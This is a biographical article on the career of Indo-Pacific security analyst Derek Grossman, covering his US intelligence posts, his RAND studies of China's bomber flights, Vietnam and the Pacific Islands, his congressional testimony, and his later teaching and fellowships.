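# Derek Grossman: career in US intelligence, at RAND and since

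## Education, early China work and posts in US intelligence

Derek Grossman is an American analyst of security in the Indo-Pacific, which in US policy usage runs from India to the Pacific Islands. He studied political science and Asian studies, worked on China at two Washington research organisations, and then spent more than a decade in the US intelligence community. By October 2016 he had moved to RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the government and the armed forces. He became a senior defense analyst there and wrote mostly about China and its neighbours. He also teaches at the University of Southern California (USC). In August 2026 his author page at The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, described him as a USC professor and as founder and chief analyst of Indo-Pacific Solutions, a consulting firm. It did not mention RAND.

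Most of what the public can know about Grossman's government years comes from the short biographical notes that journals print with articles and universities put on staff pages. The subject usually supplies the text, the host has little reason to check it, and it can stay online for years after the facts have changed. In March 2026, for example, the heading of USC Dornsife's faculty page *Derek Grossman* gave his title as part-time professor of the practice, a teaching title that universities award for professional experience, but the biography underneath still described him as an adjunct professor and a RAND analyst.

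The notes also share their wording. The fullest, USCC's *Derek Grossman* (2019), comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. An undated note from a foreign-affairs forum in Los Angeles, Pacific Council's *Derek Grossman*, matches it almost sentence for sentence. Agreement among several notes is therefore about as strong as evidence as one statement by Grossman. It is still decent evidence of where he worked, since some readers had presumably worked there too, but much weaker evidence of how important any of the work was.

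### Education and first jobs

Grossman earned a BA with honors in political science and Asian studies from the University of Michigan and an MA in US national security policy from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. The notes don't include graduation years, and the later, shorter ones omit the honors.

His first listed job was at the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, where he "supported" what was then the Center for Northeast Asia Policy Studies. No job title is listed, so his work could have been research, event planning or office work. He then joined the Jamestown Foundation, a private nonprofit organisation in Washington, as China program manager and editor of its journal *China Brief*.

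*China Brief* published information and analysis on Greater China every two weeks. Some of the editor's work in those years can be seen in its special issues, which collected articles by several specialists on one subject and opened with an editor's note. Two appeared in May 2005. *China Brief*'s *Editor's Note for Special Issue on China-Mongolia Relations* (2005) introduced articles on Mongolian worries about Chinese leverage, and *China Brief*'s *Editor's Note for Special Issue on China and the Middle East* (2005) introduced articles on oil demand and arms sales. An editor could also write for the journal. Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2009) opens with a column on Taiwan by L.C. Russell Hsiao, then its editor.

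Grossman's time as editor is harder to date. The Jamestown Foundation, his former employer, confirms on its author page, *Derek Grossman*, that he edited the journal, but gives no dates. The online copies of the two May 2005 notes are unsigned. Rian Jensen's *Editor's Note* (2006) introduced a special issue on social unrest that January, and near the end of the year Joseph Lin, as associate editor, signed *China Brief*'s *Editor's Note* to an issue on modernization. Hsiao was on the masthead by January 2009.

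Grossman's *Giving Intelligence Analysts Their Voices Back* (2016), an article for the security website War on the Rocks, already listed RAND in its byline when it appeared that October. A later note from the commission, USCC's *Derek Grossman* (2022), gives him "over a decade" of intelligence work before RAND. Taken literally, that means he entered government by autumn 2006 at the latest, and was at Jamestown before that. Jensen was signing for the journal in January 2006, so Grossman most likely edited it in 2005 or earlier, and he may have written one or both of the unsigned notes. A few months in the middle of 2006 would also fit. If he rounded up to "over a decade", he may have entered government some months later.

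### The intelligence posts

Grossman worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and later for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's agency for intelligence on foreign militaries. He also worked for the CIA, but it is unclear from the notes whether this was before, between or after those jobs.

Only the 2019 note and the matching Pacific Council note give any detail about his work at the NSA. According to both, he "pioneered a new assessment format" and led an initiative within a directorate, one of the agency's main divisions, to improve its intelligence support to policymakers. Outsiders can't judge either achievement. Neither the format nor the number of people who adopted it is public, and "pioneered" sounds like self-description. The 2022 note mentions only that he served there. The subject of the work is more useful to know,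 because by his own account he was already working on how analysis reaches policymakers, which he wrote about in 2016.

The notes differ on whether Grossman's work at the CIA was separate from his work on the President's Daily Brief, the classified daily intelligence summary for the president and a small number of senior officials. According to the 2019 USCC note, he served "at the CIA and on the President's Daily Brief (PDB) staff", which most readers would take as two posts. According to the 2022 USCC note, he "worked at the CIA on the President's Daily Brief staff", which describes one post.

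The single-post version is more common. It appears on the USC page, in a George Washington University note (Elliott School's *Derek Justin Grossman*), and in Global Taiwan Institute's *Derek Grossman*. Lawfare's two-sentence *Derek Grossman* mentions the President's Daily Brief staff but not the CIA. These texts draw heavily on one another, so counting them does little to settle which version is correct.

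The way the agencies produce the brief is a better reason to think Grossman held a single post. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013) explains that the CIA alone ran the process until a 2004 law created the director of national intelligence, and that it continued to do most of the work afterwards. Beth Sanner, who oversaw the brief for the director's office and later presented it to President Trump, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the editors, graphics people and technical support all came together at CIA headquarters. A member of that staff would normally have worked at the CIA, whichever agency employed him, so the 2019 sentence may be a loose description of the same job. Grossman could still have held a separate CIA post. It is also unclear what he did on the staff, which needs people to edit, produce and present the brief.

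The Cipher Brief's *Derek Grossman* has the heading "Former China Analyst, Department of Defense". This could refer to his work at either the NSA or the DIA, since both belong to that department. The other notes do not specify which countries he covered in government.

At the DIA he was the daily intelligence briefer to the agency's director and to the assistant secretary of defense for Asian and Pacific security affairs, a post the Pentagon later renamed for the Indo-Pacific. Shorter biographical notes mention only the assistant secretary. No dates are given for either assignment, so the officials he briefed can't be reliably identified.

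### What a daily briefer does

A daily intelligence briefer selects reports for one senior official, presents them each day and takes back the official's questions. Treverton's study, which RAND carried out for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, gives a good public description of this routine. It reconstructs the working day of the people who delivered the President's Daily Brief around 1995.

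The printed document was ready by 5:30 in the morning. Between roughly six and nine, the briefers hand-delivered it to the officials on the list. They met some at home and briefed them in the car on the way to work, and saw others in their offices. The official read the document, and the briefer answered questions or added detail. If the briefer could not answer a question, he or she asked the agency and returned with an answer later that day or the next morning.

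By about nine the briefers were back at headquarters, where the staff asked them what questions each official had raised and whether anyone wanted more on a particular issue. The staff used those reactions, new material from secret sources and the morning's newspaper stories to draw up the list of items for the following day. They spent the rest of the day asking offices around the agency, and to some extent outside it, for contributions. Senior CIA officials received the draft for review at eight in the evening, and editing continued through the night.

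Briefers usually brought other reports along with the President's Daily Brief. When Dick Cheney was secretary of defense under George H.W. Bush, for example, he also received reports on subjects he had shown interest in and others the briefers thought he should see. To choose well, briefers had to know the official's portfolio and habits. The work also required a good deal of trust, because under Bush's rules the briefer met each official privately and took the document away afterward so that nobody could copy it.

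Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, recalled that he and his superior, Brent Scowcroft, grilled the president's briefers on their evidence before the president saw them. When the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would win Nicaragua's election, Bush bet his briefer an ice cream cone that the agency was wrong, and the briefer brought him one after Ortega lost. The briefer had to answer for a judgment that other people had probably written, which seems to have been a normal part of the job.

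Policy officials in all three administrations that Treverton studied valued the briefers at least as much as the document. James Steinberg, Bill Clinton's deputy national security adviser, found that he could make his interests known and pursue follow-up questions through his briefer. Treverton concludes from such testimony that the conversation is generally the valuable part, and that the agencies may be putting too much effort into polishing the text.

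It is uncertain how closely Grossman's mornings followed this pattern. Sanner put the readership of the President's Daily Brief at a couple of dozen people, mostly secretaries and deputy secretaries of departments. An assistant secretary ranks below them, so Grossman may have carried other material to the Pentagon. The basic cycle of choosing, presenting, answering and following up is part of the job, though. Consistent with this, Grossman's 2016 article refers in passing to the "natural filtering function" of daily briefers, who limit how many assessments reach a policymaker's desk.

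### The Galileo prize

The byline of the 2016 article also describes Grossman as the winner of the 2014 Galileo Competition, an annual intelligence community contest for ideas on improving its work. His win is the only event in his government career whose year is firmly established. According to the 2019 note, he drew on his intelligence experience, including the briefing posts, to write the winning paper.

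Ellen Ardrey (2013), who headed congressional and public affairs at the DIA, described the 2012 contest in a letter to Senator Marco Rubio about another DIA employee. The intelligence community had set up the contest in 2004. In 2012, two years before Grossman won, officers submitted 118 papers without their names or agencies, and current and former intelligence leaders judged them in two phases for relevance, quality and originality. Three authors won, and each received $10,000 and a chance to brief senior leaders. If the 2014 round worked the same way, Grossman was one of a few winners chosen from a large field by judges who were not told who had written the papers. This is the only one of his achievements in government for which other people compared his work with that of his peers.

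The paper does not seem to be public, and the notes omit its title. In the 2019 version, the competition seeks ideas to "optimize" the intelligence community's "enterprise management practices", and in the Pacific Council version, ideas to reform its "business practices". Both descriptions are too broad to show what the paper was about. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a finalist's paper from the following round, Russell Travers's *Using Counterterrorism Lessons Learned to Address other Transnational Threats* (2015). The winning papers have been harder to get. William Pierce used MuckRock, a website for public-records requests, to ask the same office for all of them from 2005 onwards. His *Galileo Awards* request (2019) joined a queue of about 600 cases. According to a later reply, about 280 cases were ahead of it, and by 2024 the request page still showed no released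 papers.

Several notes from 2019 onwards also list *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal for the intelligence community, among the places where Grossman has published. They give no title or date, so it is unclear whether the article is connected with the prize.

### The case for analyst perspectives

The War on the Rocks article is Grossman's fullest public reflection on his time in intelligence. Before an assessment reaches a policymaker, every office with a stake in it comments on the draft, and layers of managers review it. The result is the "corporate product", a single agreed view that usually carries no author's name. Grossman argues that this process is treated as peer review but produces compromise, with the wording softened until nobody objects. An analyst who disagrees has to fight colleagues, and often managers, to keep a dissent in the text, and most give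 up. In his experience, some people deliberately use this coordination process to stall dissenters.

His remedy is the "analyst perspective", a full-length article that one or more analysts would send to policymakers without coordination or review. He takes the idea from the State Department's dissent channel, which 51 diplomats had recently used to object to policy on Syria. Perspectives would supplement the official analysis, and analysts could write one only when they had no other way to get a dissenting view to policymakers. They would have to sign it, follow the intelligence community's analytic standards and avoid giving policy advice. The number they could write each year might also be capped.

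Grossman addresses the concern that policymakers might cherry-pick the perspectives that suit them. He answers that they already do this with existing assessments, and that one more respected view would help them compare. Another concern is that ideological analysts might use the channel to win attention. He expects the bylines and the cap to restrain them, the briefers to filter what gets through, and the intelligence community's ombudsman to investigate complaints about objectivity.

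The first answer is weak because officials who already cherry-pick might do it more if they had a signed, full-length dissent, which is much easier to quote than the short paragraph a dissenter gets now. Grossman wants to free analysts from gatekeepers, but his second answer leaves the briefer as one, with no rule about which perspectives the official must see.

The evidence supports Grossman's diagnosis better than his remedy. Several senior officials in Treverton's study preferred the State Department's own morning summary to the President's Daily Brief because it was edgier and had more of a point of view, and Treverton doubted that a fully coordinated document was always the right product. Sanner found that almost all the officials who received such assessments appreciated dissenting views, even those they disagreed with. But she was praising a coordinated memo that had given a dissent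 ample room. If coordinated papers can regularly give dissent that much room, analysts have less need of a separate channel. Grossman conceded in 2016 that coordinated papers had begun to include more differing views, though he thought the improvement marginal.

Grossman does not connect the article to the prize paper. It may be a public version of that paper, since its theme would suit the contest and the byline beneath the text mentions the win, but it could just as well be a new argument from the same experience.

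## Research at RAND on China and its neighbours

Dated reports, journals and hearing records make Grossman's work at RAND easier to trace than his government service. His earliest known RAND byline is on the War on the Rocks article of 20 October 2016, which lists him as a "senior project associate". The first firmly dated use of his later title, senior defense analyst, is from January 2018, in the note that the journal *Asia Policy* printed with his *Can Vietnam's Military Stand Up to China in the South China Sea* (2018). He may have had the title a few months earlier, since the Jamestown Foundation's undated author page shows it above an article about the Chinese Communist Party congress of October 2017. He still held it in May 2023, when the U.S. House of Representatives listed him as a witness at a hearing.

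He presumably joined RAND between 2014, when he won the Galileo prize, and October 2016. In the *Asia Policy* article he thanked people for their help with the research over the previous two years, so he had started it by about the beginning of 2016, and was at RAND by then if it was RAND work from the outset. The disclaimer under the October 2016 article mentions the DIA and the Defense Department but not RAND, which also fits a recent departure from government. This is weak evidence because the same disclaimer is still in his Jamestown biography, beside an article from at least a year later.

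### What a RAND analyst does

RAND's defense analysts spend much of their time on questions that government clients pay RAND to study. Most of the money for the studies described here came through two federally funded research centres at RAND. Project AIR FORCE works for the Air Force. The National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Pentagon's agencies, including its intelligence agencies.

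RAND's clients often see results long before the public does. RAND finished the research for Grossman's *Regional Responses to U.S.-China Competition in the Indo-Pacific* (2020), a report on Vietnam, in September 2019 and shared the work with the Air Force that month. A draft followed in January 2020. Peer reviewers and Air Force specialists read it, and RAND published the report later that year. RAND states in such reports that they do not necessarily reflect its clients' opinions.

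The topics of Grossman's reports therefore partly reflect what the Air Force and the Pentagon wanted to know. Analysts have more freedom to choose their arguments when they write articles or testify to Congress.

His stated focus shifted somewhat during these years, away from China's actions towards its neighbours and towards how they respond. His 2019 USCC biographical note describes an interest in China's relations with Vietnam, India, Pakistan, Taiwan, Japan and the Koreas. According to his 2022 USCC note, he had led or taken part in numerous RAND studies of how countries in the region respond to competition between the United States and China. The note emphasises Cambodia, India, Indonesia, the Pacific Islands, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam. It does not separate the studies he led from those he only joined, but the title pages of several show his role.

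### Studies for the Air Force

One early subject was the Chinese air force. In *Chinese Bomber Flights Around Taiwan*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Grossman and Ma (September 2017) asked why China had begun sending long-range bombers around the island. They counted two such flights in late 2016 and at least five more in the two months before they wrote.

The three then joined Michael S. Chase in a larger study, *China's Long-Range Bomber Flights* (Grossman, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2018), which RAND published on 14 November 2018. They counted at least 38 flights over water throughout the Asia-Pacific since March 2015, and asked what drove them and how the United States and its partners should respond. They drew on Chinese commentary on the flights and interviews in Taipei and Tokyo. RAND's public summary does not name a sponsor, but they addressed their recommendations first to the US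 Air Force, so it was probably the client.

They concluded that Chinese leaders had at least four aims for the flights: to signal resolve over China's maritime claims, to give crews realistic training, to supply achievements to advertise at home and, around Taiwan, to put pressure on President Tsai Ing-wen. Tsai had declined to endorse the "1992 Consensus", the formula on one China that Beijing treats as a condition for official dialogue. The evidence for these aims is indirect, since commentators and foreign observers can report what a flight appeared to be for but not what the leadership decided. But if the flights were useful even just as training, China had a reason to continue them whatever other governments did.

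For that reason, Grossman and his colleagues told the Air Force not to expect to persuade China to stop the flights. They recommended joint intercepts with Japan, publicised air defense exercises with affected countries, better defenses for US bases, especially on Guam, and possibly more American bomber flights in the region. They also wanted Washington to publish more about what the Chinese aircraft were doing. The advice is somewhat inconsistent, because they also describe the intercepts as an effective way to discourage increasingly provocative flights. Both positions can hold only if China would keep flying but choose less provocative routes under pressure, and RAND's summary gives no example of that happening.

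The Air Force also commissioned *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), the study furthest from Grossman's usual subjects. It examined which military uses of AI the United States, China and Russia were pursuing, what ethical and legal risks these raised, and whether American self-restraint could become a disadvantage. Grossman is the last of seven listed authors. Between October 2017 and September 2018 the team interviewed 29 specialists, surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States and reviewed Chinese and Russian publications. They recommended that the Air Force continue developing military AI with human control suited to each situation, and thought an international ban on autonomous weapons unlikely in the near term. The Air Force had the report in October 2018, but it was not cleared for public release until March 2020, and the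 team warned that it was no longer current. One chapter covers China, which would suit Grossman's background, but the front matter and introduction don't credit chapters to individual authors. Readers therefore can't tell which parts he wrote or assume that the team's conclusions are his personal views.

### Vietnam

Grossman is the only named author of the 2020 report on Vietnam. Pacific Air Forces, the US Air Force command for the region, sponsored it as part of a series on how individual countries were responding to US-China competition. Bonny Lin and Michael S. Chase managed the project. The report examined how much influence the United States and China each had in Vietnam and how far the United States could increase its share.

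To answer them, Grossman applied a framework that RAND had developed for grading the two powers' influence in three areas: diplomatic and political, economic, and security and military. He drew on data sets, English and Vietnamese sources, and dozens of anonymous interviews with Vietnamese officials, officers and experts. Most of the interviews took place in April 2019, and some came from a 2017 project. He conducted them in English, and a RAND colleague, Huynh Trung Dung, found and translated the Vietnamese material.

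Grossman found that in Vietnam the United States was slightly ahead of China in diplomacy and politics and clearly ahead in security, while China dominated economically. Overall he gave China a "healthy edge". This verdict evidently depends on how much weight the economy gets, since the United States led in two of the three categories. He also based it on his judgement that good relations with China, a neighbour Vietnam cannot avoid, would remain the Vietnamese leadership's top priority. Disputes in the South China Sea were pushing Vietnam towards the United States, but he doubted that it would favour Washington over Beijing without a major change there.

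His main advice to Washington was to let the relationship develop at Vietnam's pace and avoid suggesting that Vietnam must choose a side. He favoured regular, well-prepared contacts over a larger number of them. He also urged the United States to compete with China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas infrastructure and investment, in Cambodia and Laos, because Vietnamese officials feared encirclement by countries dependent on China. He suggested that the US Air Force could help Vietnam's air force with maintenance and safety, and could hold joint activities away from Vietnamese bases, where Vietnam was sensitive about visitors.

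The interviews give the report material that an analyst working from Washington would not have had, but they also limit it. The Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, which belongs to the foreign ministry, hosted both of Grossman's trips, and officials speaking to an American researcher under those arrangements had reason to present Vietnam's balancing as steady and deliberate. The peer review was not entirely independent either. One of the three reviewers, Captain Christopher Sharman, had recently written a commentary with Grossman on Vietnam's defense policy, *How to Read Vietnam's Latest Defense White Paper* (2019). Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the other two reviewers, Rich Girven and Andrew Scobell, did not work on that commentary.

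According to the 2020 report, Vietnam's leaders limited defense cooperation with the United States partly because they feared antagonising China. Grossman and Orner (2021) examined the Chinese side in *Chinese Perceptions of Vietnam's Relations* and thought a strong reaction unlikely. They expected Beijing to barely respond if Vietnam raised its partnership with the United States from "comprehensive" to "strategic", a higher grade in Vietnamese usage. If they were right, Vietnam could work more closely with the United States than its leaders believed. Vietnam went further in September 2023 and gave the United States its highest grade, which China already held. The upgrade fits Grossman's expectation of closer ties, but it doesn't show that Vietnam now prefers Washington.

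### The Pacific Islands

Grossman was led to work on the Pacific by a study that Congress called for in the defense authorization act for 2018. It was to be an independent, unclassified study of US interests and Chinese influence in the Freely Associated States: Palau, the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Under agreements called Compacts of Free Association, the United States defends these independent countries, gives them economic aid and admits their citizens without visas. In return, it has exclusive military access to their land, waters and airspace, an area roughly the size of the continental United States.

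The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored *America's Pacific Island Allies* (2019), which RAND released that August, as RNZ (2019) reported. Grossman is the first of its eight authors. The others are Chase and Ma, who also worked on the bomber study, and Gerard Finin, Wallace Gregson, Jeffrey W. Hornung, Jordan R. Reimer and Alice Shih. They combined Chinese publications with official papers, academic work and interviews with American and foreign officials and scholars, and based their judgments on themes that recurred across these sources.

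The most concrete evidence concerned economic pressure. By 2015 more than half of all visitors to Palau were Chinese. China apparently cut their numbers sharply in November 2017, and the authors thought it was almost certainly trying to make Palau drop its recognition of Taiwan. China was also charging extra taxes on ships registered in the Marshall Islands, then the world's third-largest registry. In Micronesia, which already recognised Beijing, Chinese officials had suggested that they might add to the trust fund the government would depend on once American grants ended.

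The grants were due to end after the 2023 fiscal year for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, and a year later for Palau. Grossman and his colleagues concluded that the three countries were more open to Chinese money than at any time since independence, and that failing to keep up American funding would be a "self-inflicted wound". Their evidence for China's economic influence is stronger than their evidence for its military plans. They said that Chinese analysts had published little on these three countries in particular, and their discussion of possible naval supply ports relies on what at least one Chinese observer argued about the Pacific as a whole.

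### Testimony to the US-China commission

Grossman returned to the subject on 3 August 2022, when he testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission about Chinese diplomacy in the Pacific, on a panel with Alan Tidwell of Georgetown University. The Commission's transcript, *Hearing on Challenges from Chinese Policy in 2022* (2022), also covers China's Covid policy and the war in Ukraine. China had signed a security agreement with Solomon Islands that April, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, had then toured eight countries in ten days to promote a regional pact. In his prepared statement, the hearing's co-chair, James Mann, called China's conduct "increasingly alarming" and wanted it to serve as a wake-up call.

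The written testimony, Grossman's *China's Gambit in the Pacific* (2022), is calmer. He wrote that China wanted to take away Taiwan's remaining diplomatic partners, gain access to fish, minerals and other resources, and weaken the American military position in the western Pacific. He then compared each aim with the results. Solomon Islands and Kiribati had switched recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019, but four Pacific countries still recognised Taiwan and seemed committed to it. China had done well from mining in Papua New Guinea, but governments remained wary of its activity at sea. The Solomon Islands agreement was a real gain, but China had negotiated it in secret and bypassed the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, which works by consensus. The countries on Wang's tour turned down the regional pact.

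He concluded that the United States and its allies should stop assuming they were losing influence in the region, without becoming complacent. He thought they did not need to spend heavily on protecting Taiwan's ties there, and would gain more by helping with the Forum's priorities, above all climate change, than by openly competing with China. He also advised against military responses. In his view, even a Chinese base in Solomon Islands or Kiribati would not necessarily transform the military balance, and the American and Australian plan to refurbish a naval base in Papua New Guinea would only raise tensions. The South China Morning Post opened its report of the hearing with his warning against a military build-up.

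Grossman made five recommendations to Congress and the government:

- act on climate change, preferably through legislation, because inaction damages American credibility in the islands
- support bills devoted to the Pacific, such as the BLUE Pacific Act, which covered climate, pandemic recovery and disaster preparedness
- use existing programmes, including National Guard partnerships, for health and development work
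- fund the renewed Compacts of Free Association at no less than their current level
- consider opening a diplomatic mission in every Pacific Island state.

The recommendation on the compacts is in some tension with the warning against militarisation, since he valued them for the military access they provide. He answered that the compacts were decades old, so renewing them would not signal anything new. That is reasonable, though China may disagree. In the bomber study, he and his co-authors had proposed intercepts, exercises and more American flights. But he thought the United States would lose support in the islands if it sent military signals there. The islands' governments had just rejected great-power competition at their own summit.

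Some of the evidence was thin. The Forum had excluded outside partners from its July summit but then invited Vice President Kamala Harris to speak by video, and Grossman treated this single invitation as a leading sign of American influence. He described Chinese bribery of officials as probable but gave no example, and he acknowledged in a footnote that he had heard of a secret fisheries deal between China and Kiribati only anecdotally. RAND distinguishes testimony from its research publications, and Grossman stated that the opinions were his alone.

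According to the 2022 note from USCC, he had not testified to the commission before, so the purpose of its 2019 note is unclear. The 2019 document's file name, 070119, suggests 1 July 2019, but the text does not mention a hearing or any other event, so the note alone is not evidence that he appeared that year. He may have attended a less formal event, such as a roundtable or a staff briefing, or the commission may have considered him for a hearing at which he did not speak.

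Grossman presented *Chinese Strategy in the Freely Associated States and American Territories* (2023) as testimony to a House subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He reused part of the 2022 text, which he acknowledged in a footnote, and again listed the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu as Taiwan's partners in the region. In 2022 he had described the four as firmly committed to Taiwan for the long term, though he allowed that elections could bring in leaders with other views. Nauru switched to Beijing in January 2024, less than two years later.

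## Teaching, public commentary and work after RAND

According to USCC's note for the August 2022 hearing where he testified about the Pacific, Grossman was also an adjunct professor at the University of Southern California and a fellow of the Perth USAsia Centre in Australia while at RAND. He also wrote often for the press. After he left RAND in 2025, the visible part of his career became teaching, fellowships, commentary and his own consulting firm.

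### University teaching

An adjunct professor is a part-time teacher, usually without the research duties or job security of permanent staff. Grossman may have started teaching at USC before 2022. His biographical note on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, dates from November 2019 and does not mention teaching, but it is only two sentences long.

His academic title seems to have changed around the time he left RAND. In April 2025, a Nikkei Asia byline still listed him as an adjunct professor, as reproduced by the news aggregator Ground News in *Trump's early moves should give Taiwan confidence* (2025). That August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, announced a fellowship for him and gave his title as professor of the practice of political science and international relations (CNAS, 2025). USC Dornsife's page on him uses the same title.

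Bylines often shorten this part-time title. The Business Times calls him a professor of political science and international relations, and the German broadcaster DW calls him a USC professor. Readers could easily take either description to mean a full-time professorship. USC's page does not list his courses, so it is unclear what he teaches there.

George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs lists Grossman as a part-time lecturer with one course, IAFF 6186, Asian Security. The page doesn't give any terms, so he may have taught the course once or several times. It was online in December 2025 but still listed him as working at RAND, so it is poor evidence that he was teaching at the university that month.

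### Commentary during the RAND years

Grossman's biographical notes list many outlets that have published him, including The Diplomat, Foreign Policy, Nikkei Asia, The Hill and World Politics Review. The Elliott School's version adds Foreign Affairs. The lists mix opinion sites with academic journals such as International Security and omit article titles, so they show the range of his work but give little indication of how much of it was research. He has also given interviews to the BBC, CNN, NPR, The New York Times and other media.

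The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, has the best dated record of his articles. He wrote six in the six months from October 2020, four of them on Vietnam, and six more by November 2024. The early ones build on his RAND work. In "Vietnam Is Losing Its Best Friends to China", for example, he argued that China's economic influence was drawing Cambodia and Laos away from Vietnam. Vietnamese officials had told him they feared this kind of encirclement.

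In several of the articles, Grossman contrasts what a leader says with what the government does. President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines had announced a "pivot to China", but in December 2020 Grossman wrote that the country's ties with the United States were as strong as ever. Three years later he argued that President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea had helped stabilise relations with China despite his tough talk about Beijing.

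He also publicly discussed the subjects of his testimony. In December 2019 he joined a ChinaFile discussion of what Beijing wanted from the Pacific Islands. In May 2022, three months before he appeared before the US-China commission, Michael Sobolik interviewed him about the Solomon Islands security pact for AFPC's *Great Power Podcast*.

On 1 November 2024, days before the US presidential election, The Diplomat published Grossman's "The State – and Fate – of America's Indo-Pacific Alliances". He argued that the American alliance network kept developing mainly because of China, which mattered more than anything in Washington's politics.

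### The Xiangshan Forum interview

In September 2024 Grossman went to Beijing for the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that China hosts. It was his first time there. Huang Zhijin, a reporter for the website China-US Focus, interviewed him during the event, on 12 September judging by his remark that the 5 November election was 54 days away.

Huang put several common Chinese criticisms of American policy to Grossman. Asked whether the United States was trying to bait China into a war, he said "Absolutely not", and added that he had sensed this perception since he landed. He conceded more on containment, saying that American strategy was at a minimum about competing with China, but that at the far end there was an element of containment. He denied that Washington was using the Philippines, Japan and Australia as pawns, because these countries came to it for help and were also working more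 with one another. That fairly answers the charge about pawns, but cooperation can contain China even when the allies ask for it.

Grossman was doubtful about a new agreement on Taiwan. The three joint communiqués, in which Washington and Beijing set the terms of their relations in the 1970s and early 1980s, date from a time when China was weak, and he was not sure they still bound Beijing. He cited a Chinese contact who had told him, off the record, that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea no longer suited a great power. Nobody can check the remark, and one anonymous opinion is weak evidence of Beijing's policy. He thought Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, was unlikely to push for formal independence because Lai knew the consequences.

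Much of the conversation was about Trump. Grossman expected Kamala Harris to keep most or all of Joe Biden's Indo-Pacific strategy. Trump had started that strategy in his first term, but Grossman thought he might abandon it for a "grand bargain" in which China offered him something he wanted, so he guessed that Beijing slightly preferred Trump. Grossman would not speculate whether Taiwan could be part of such a deal, but he said that Trump, unlike some of his advisers, had put China ahead of Taiwan in his first term.

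### The report on the India-China border

Grossman wrote *India-China Border Tensions and U.S. Strategy in the Indo-Pacific* with Lisa Curtis, the director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program. CNAS lists it on his profile with two shorter pieces they wrote together, "Trouble at the Roof of the World" and "Why India-China Conflict may Escalate, why US Needs to Be on India's Side".

The last headline, which an editor may have written, bluntly states their position that conflict between India and China could grow and that Washington should support India. Grossman also argued in The Diplomat in March 2023 that no country was better placed than India to mediate between Washington and Moscow over Ukraine. The CNAS profile beside the border report describes him as a RAND analyst, so he probably wrote the report as an outside author, before he became a fellow at CNAS.

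### Leaving RAND

Grossman appears to have left RAND between April and August 2025, judging by dated bylines. A Nikkei Asia article dated 4 April and listed by Ground News described him as a senior defense analyst at RAND. On 26 August, CNAS described him as a former senior defense analyst there.

He might have left RAND a little before April, since a byline can already be out of date when it is published. But this one had probably been revised fairly recently, because it gave his title as adjunct professor "in the practice of" his subject, a phrase missing from the older notes. Later RAND bylines may also exist, which would narrow the period further.

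The CNAS announcement also contains the earliest dated mention of his consulting firm, Indo-Pacific Solutions, LLC, which examines the region's geopolitics. Neither CNAS nor The Business Times mentions clients or other staff, so Grossman may run a sizeable business or work alone.

### The fellowships

Grossman held his Perth fellowship while he was at RAND. The Perth USAsia Centre's *Fellows Alumni* lists him in its 2022 group with four others: a manager at a corporate advisory firm, an adviser to an Indonesian minister, a social entrepreneur from Vietnam and an investment bank analyst. Given this mix, the fellowship looks more like a professional network than a research job.

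He joined the CNAS Indo-Pacific program in August 2025 as one of four new adjunct senior fellows. Curtis, his co-author on the border report, welcomed the group on the organisation's behalf.

By early 2026 he was also a visiting senior fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. He spoke there in a seminar listed as NYSEAN's *What to Make of Trump’s Southeast Asia Strategy?*, held around 19 or 20 March, judging by the neighbouring entries in the events calendar.

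Grossman's fellowships at ISEAS and CNAS both seem to have ended by July 2026, when Fulcrum, the ISEAS commentary site, described them in the past tense. Fulcrum should be reliable on the ISEAS post but is a less direct source for the CNAS one. Grossman was still at CNAS in about May, when he appeared as a CNAS fellow in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Is the Quad Fracturing as US Priorities Shift?*. If both sources are right, he left CNAS between late spring and July.

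### Writing on Trump's second term

The grand bargain that Grossman had discussed in Beijing became a recurring subject after Trump returned to office. Grossman was fairly reassuring about Taiwan. His April 2025 article for Nikkei Asia was headlined "Trump's early moves should give Taiwan confidence", and late that year he wrote in another article there that American support had not fundamentally changed. According to Taiwan News, his reasons were that Trump had not mentioned Taiwan when he met Xi Jinping in October, had not accepted Xi's request that Washington oppose Taiwanese independence, and had declined to tell the CBS programme *60 Minutes* whether he would send forces if China invaded.

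The refusal of Xi's request is the best of these reasons because the request was specific. Trump's silence on Taiwan at the meeting is harder to interpret, since a president might avoid the subject either to protect Taiwan or because he did not care about it.

Grossman was more worried about Southeast Asia. He explained why in an article for Fulcrum in late January or early February 2026, which Eco-Business republished as *Trump and Southeast Asia*. He noted that the Trump administration's new National Security Strategy justified concern about a Chinese attack on Taiwan partly because a third of global shipping crosses the South China Sea each year. The National Defense Strategy also emphasised open and fair trade. Grossman concluded that the United States was in the region mainly for its own economic benefit, so its support for any one country could weaken when the economics changed, for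 instance after a deal with China.

Using the Philippines as his test case, Grossman doubted that Trump would back Manila in a fight over Scarborough Shoal, which China also claims, because an "America First" president might not see Philippine waters as an American responsibility. He acknowledged that the United States and the Philippines had set up a task force for planning and intelligence sharing, and had recently patrolled together near the shoal. A US defense act had also authorised up to $2.5 billion in military assistance for 2026 to 2030, and Washington had reinstated another $500 million from the Biden years. Vietnam had even less to rely on than the Philippines, since it has no defense treaty with the United States.

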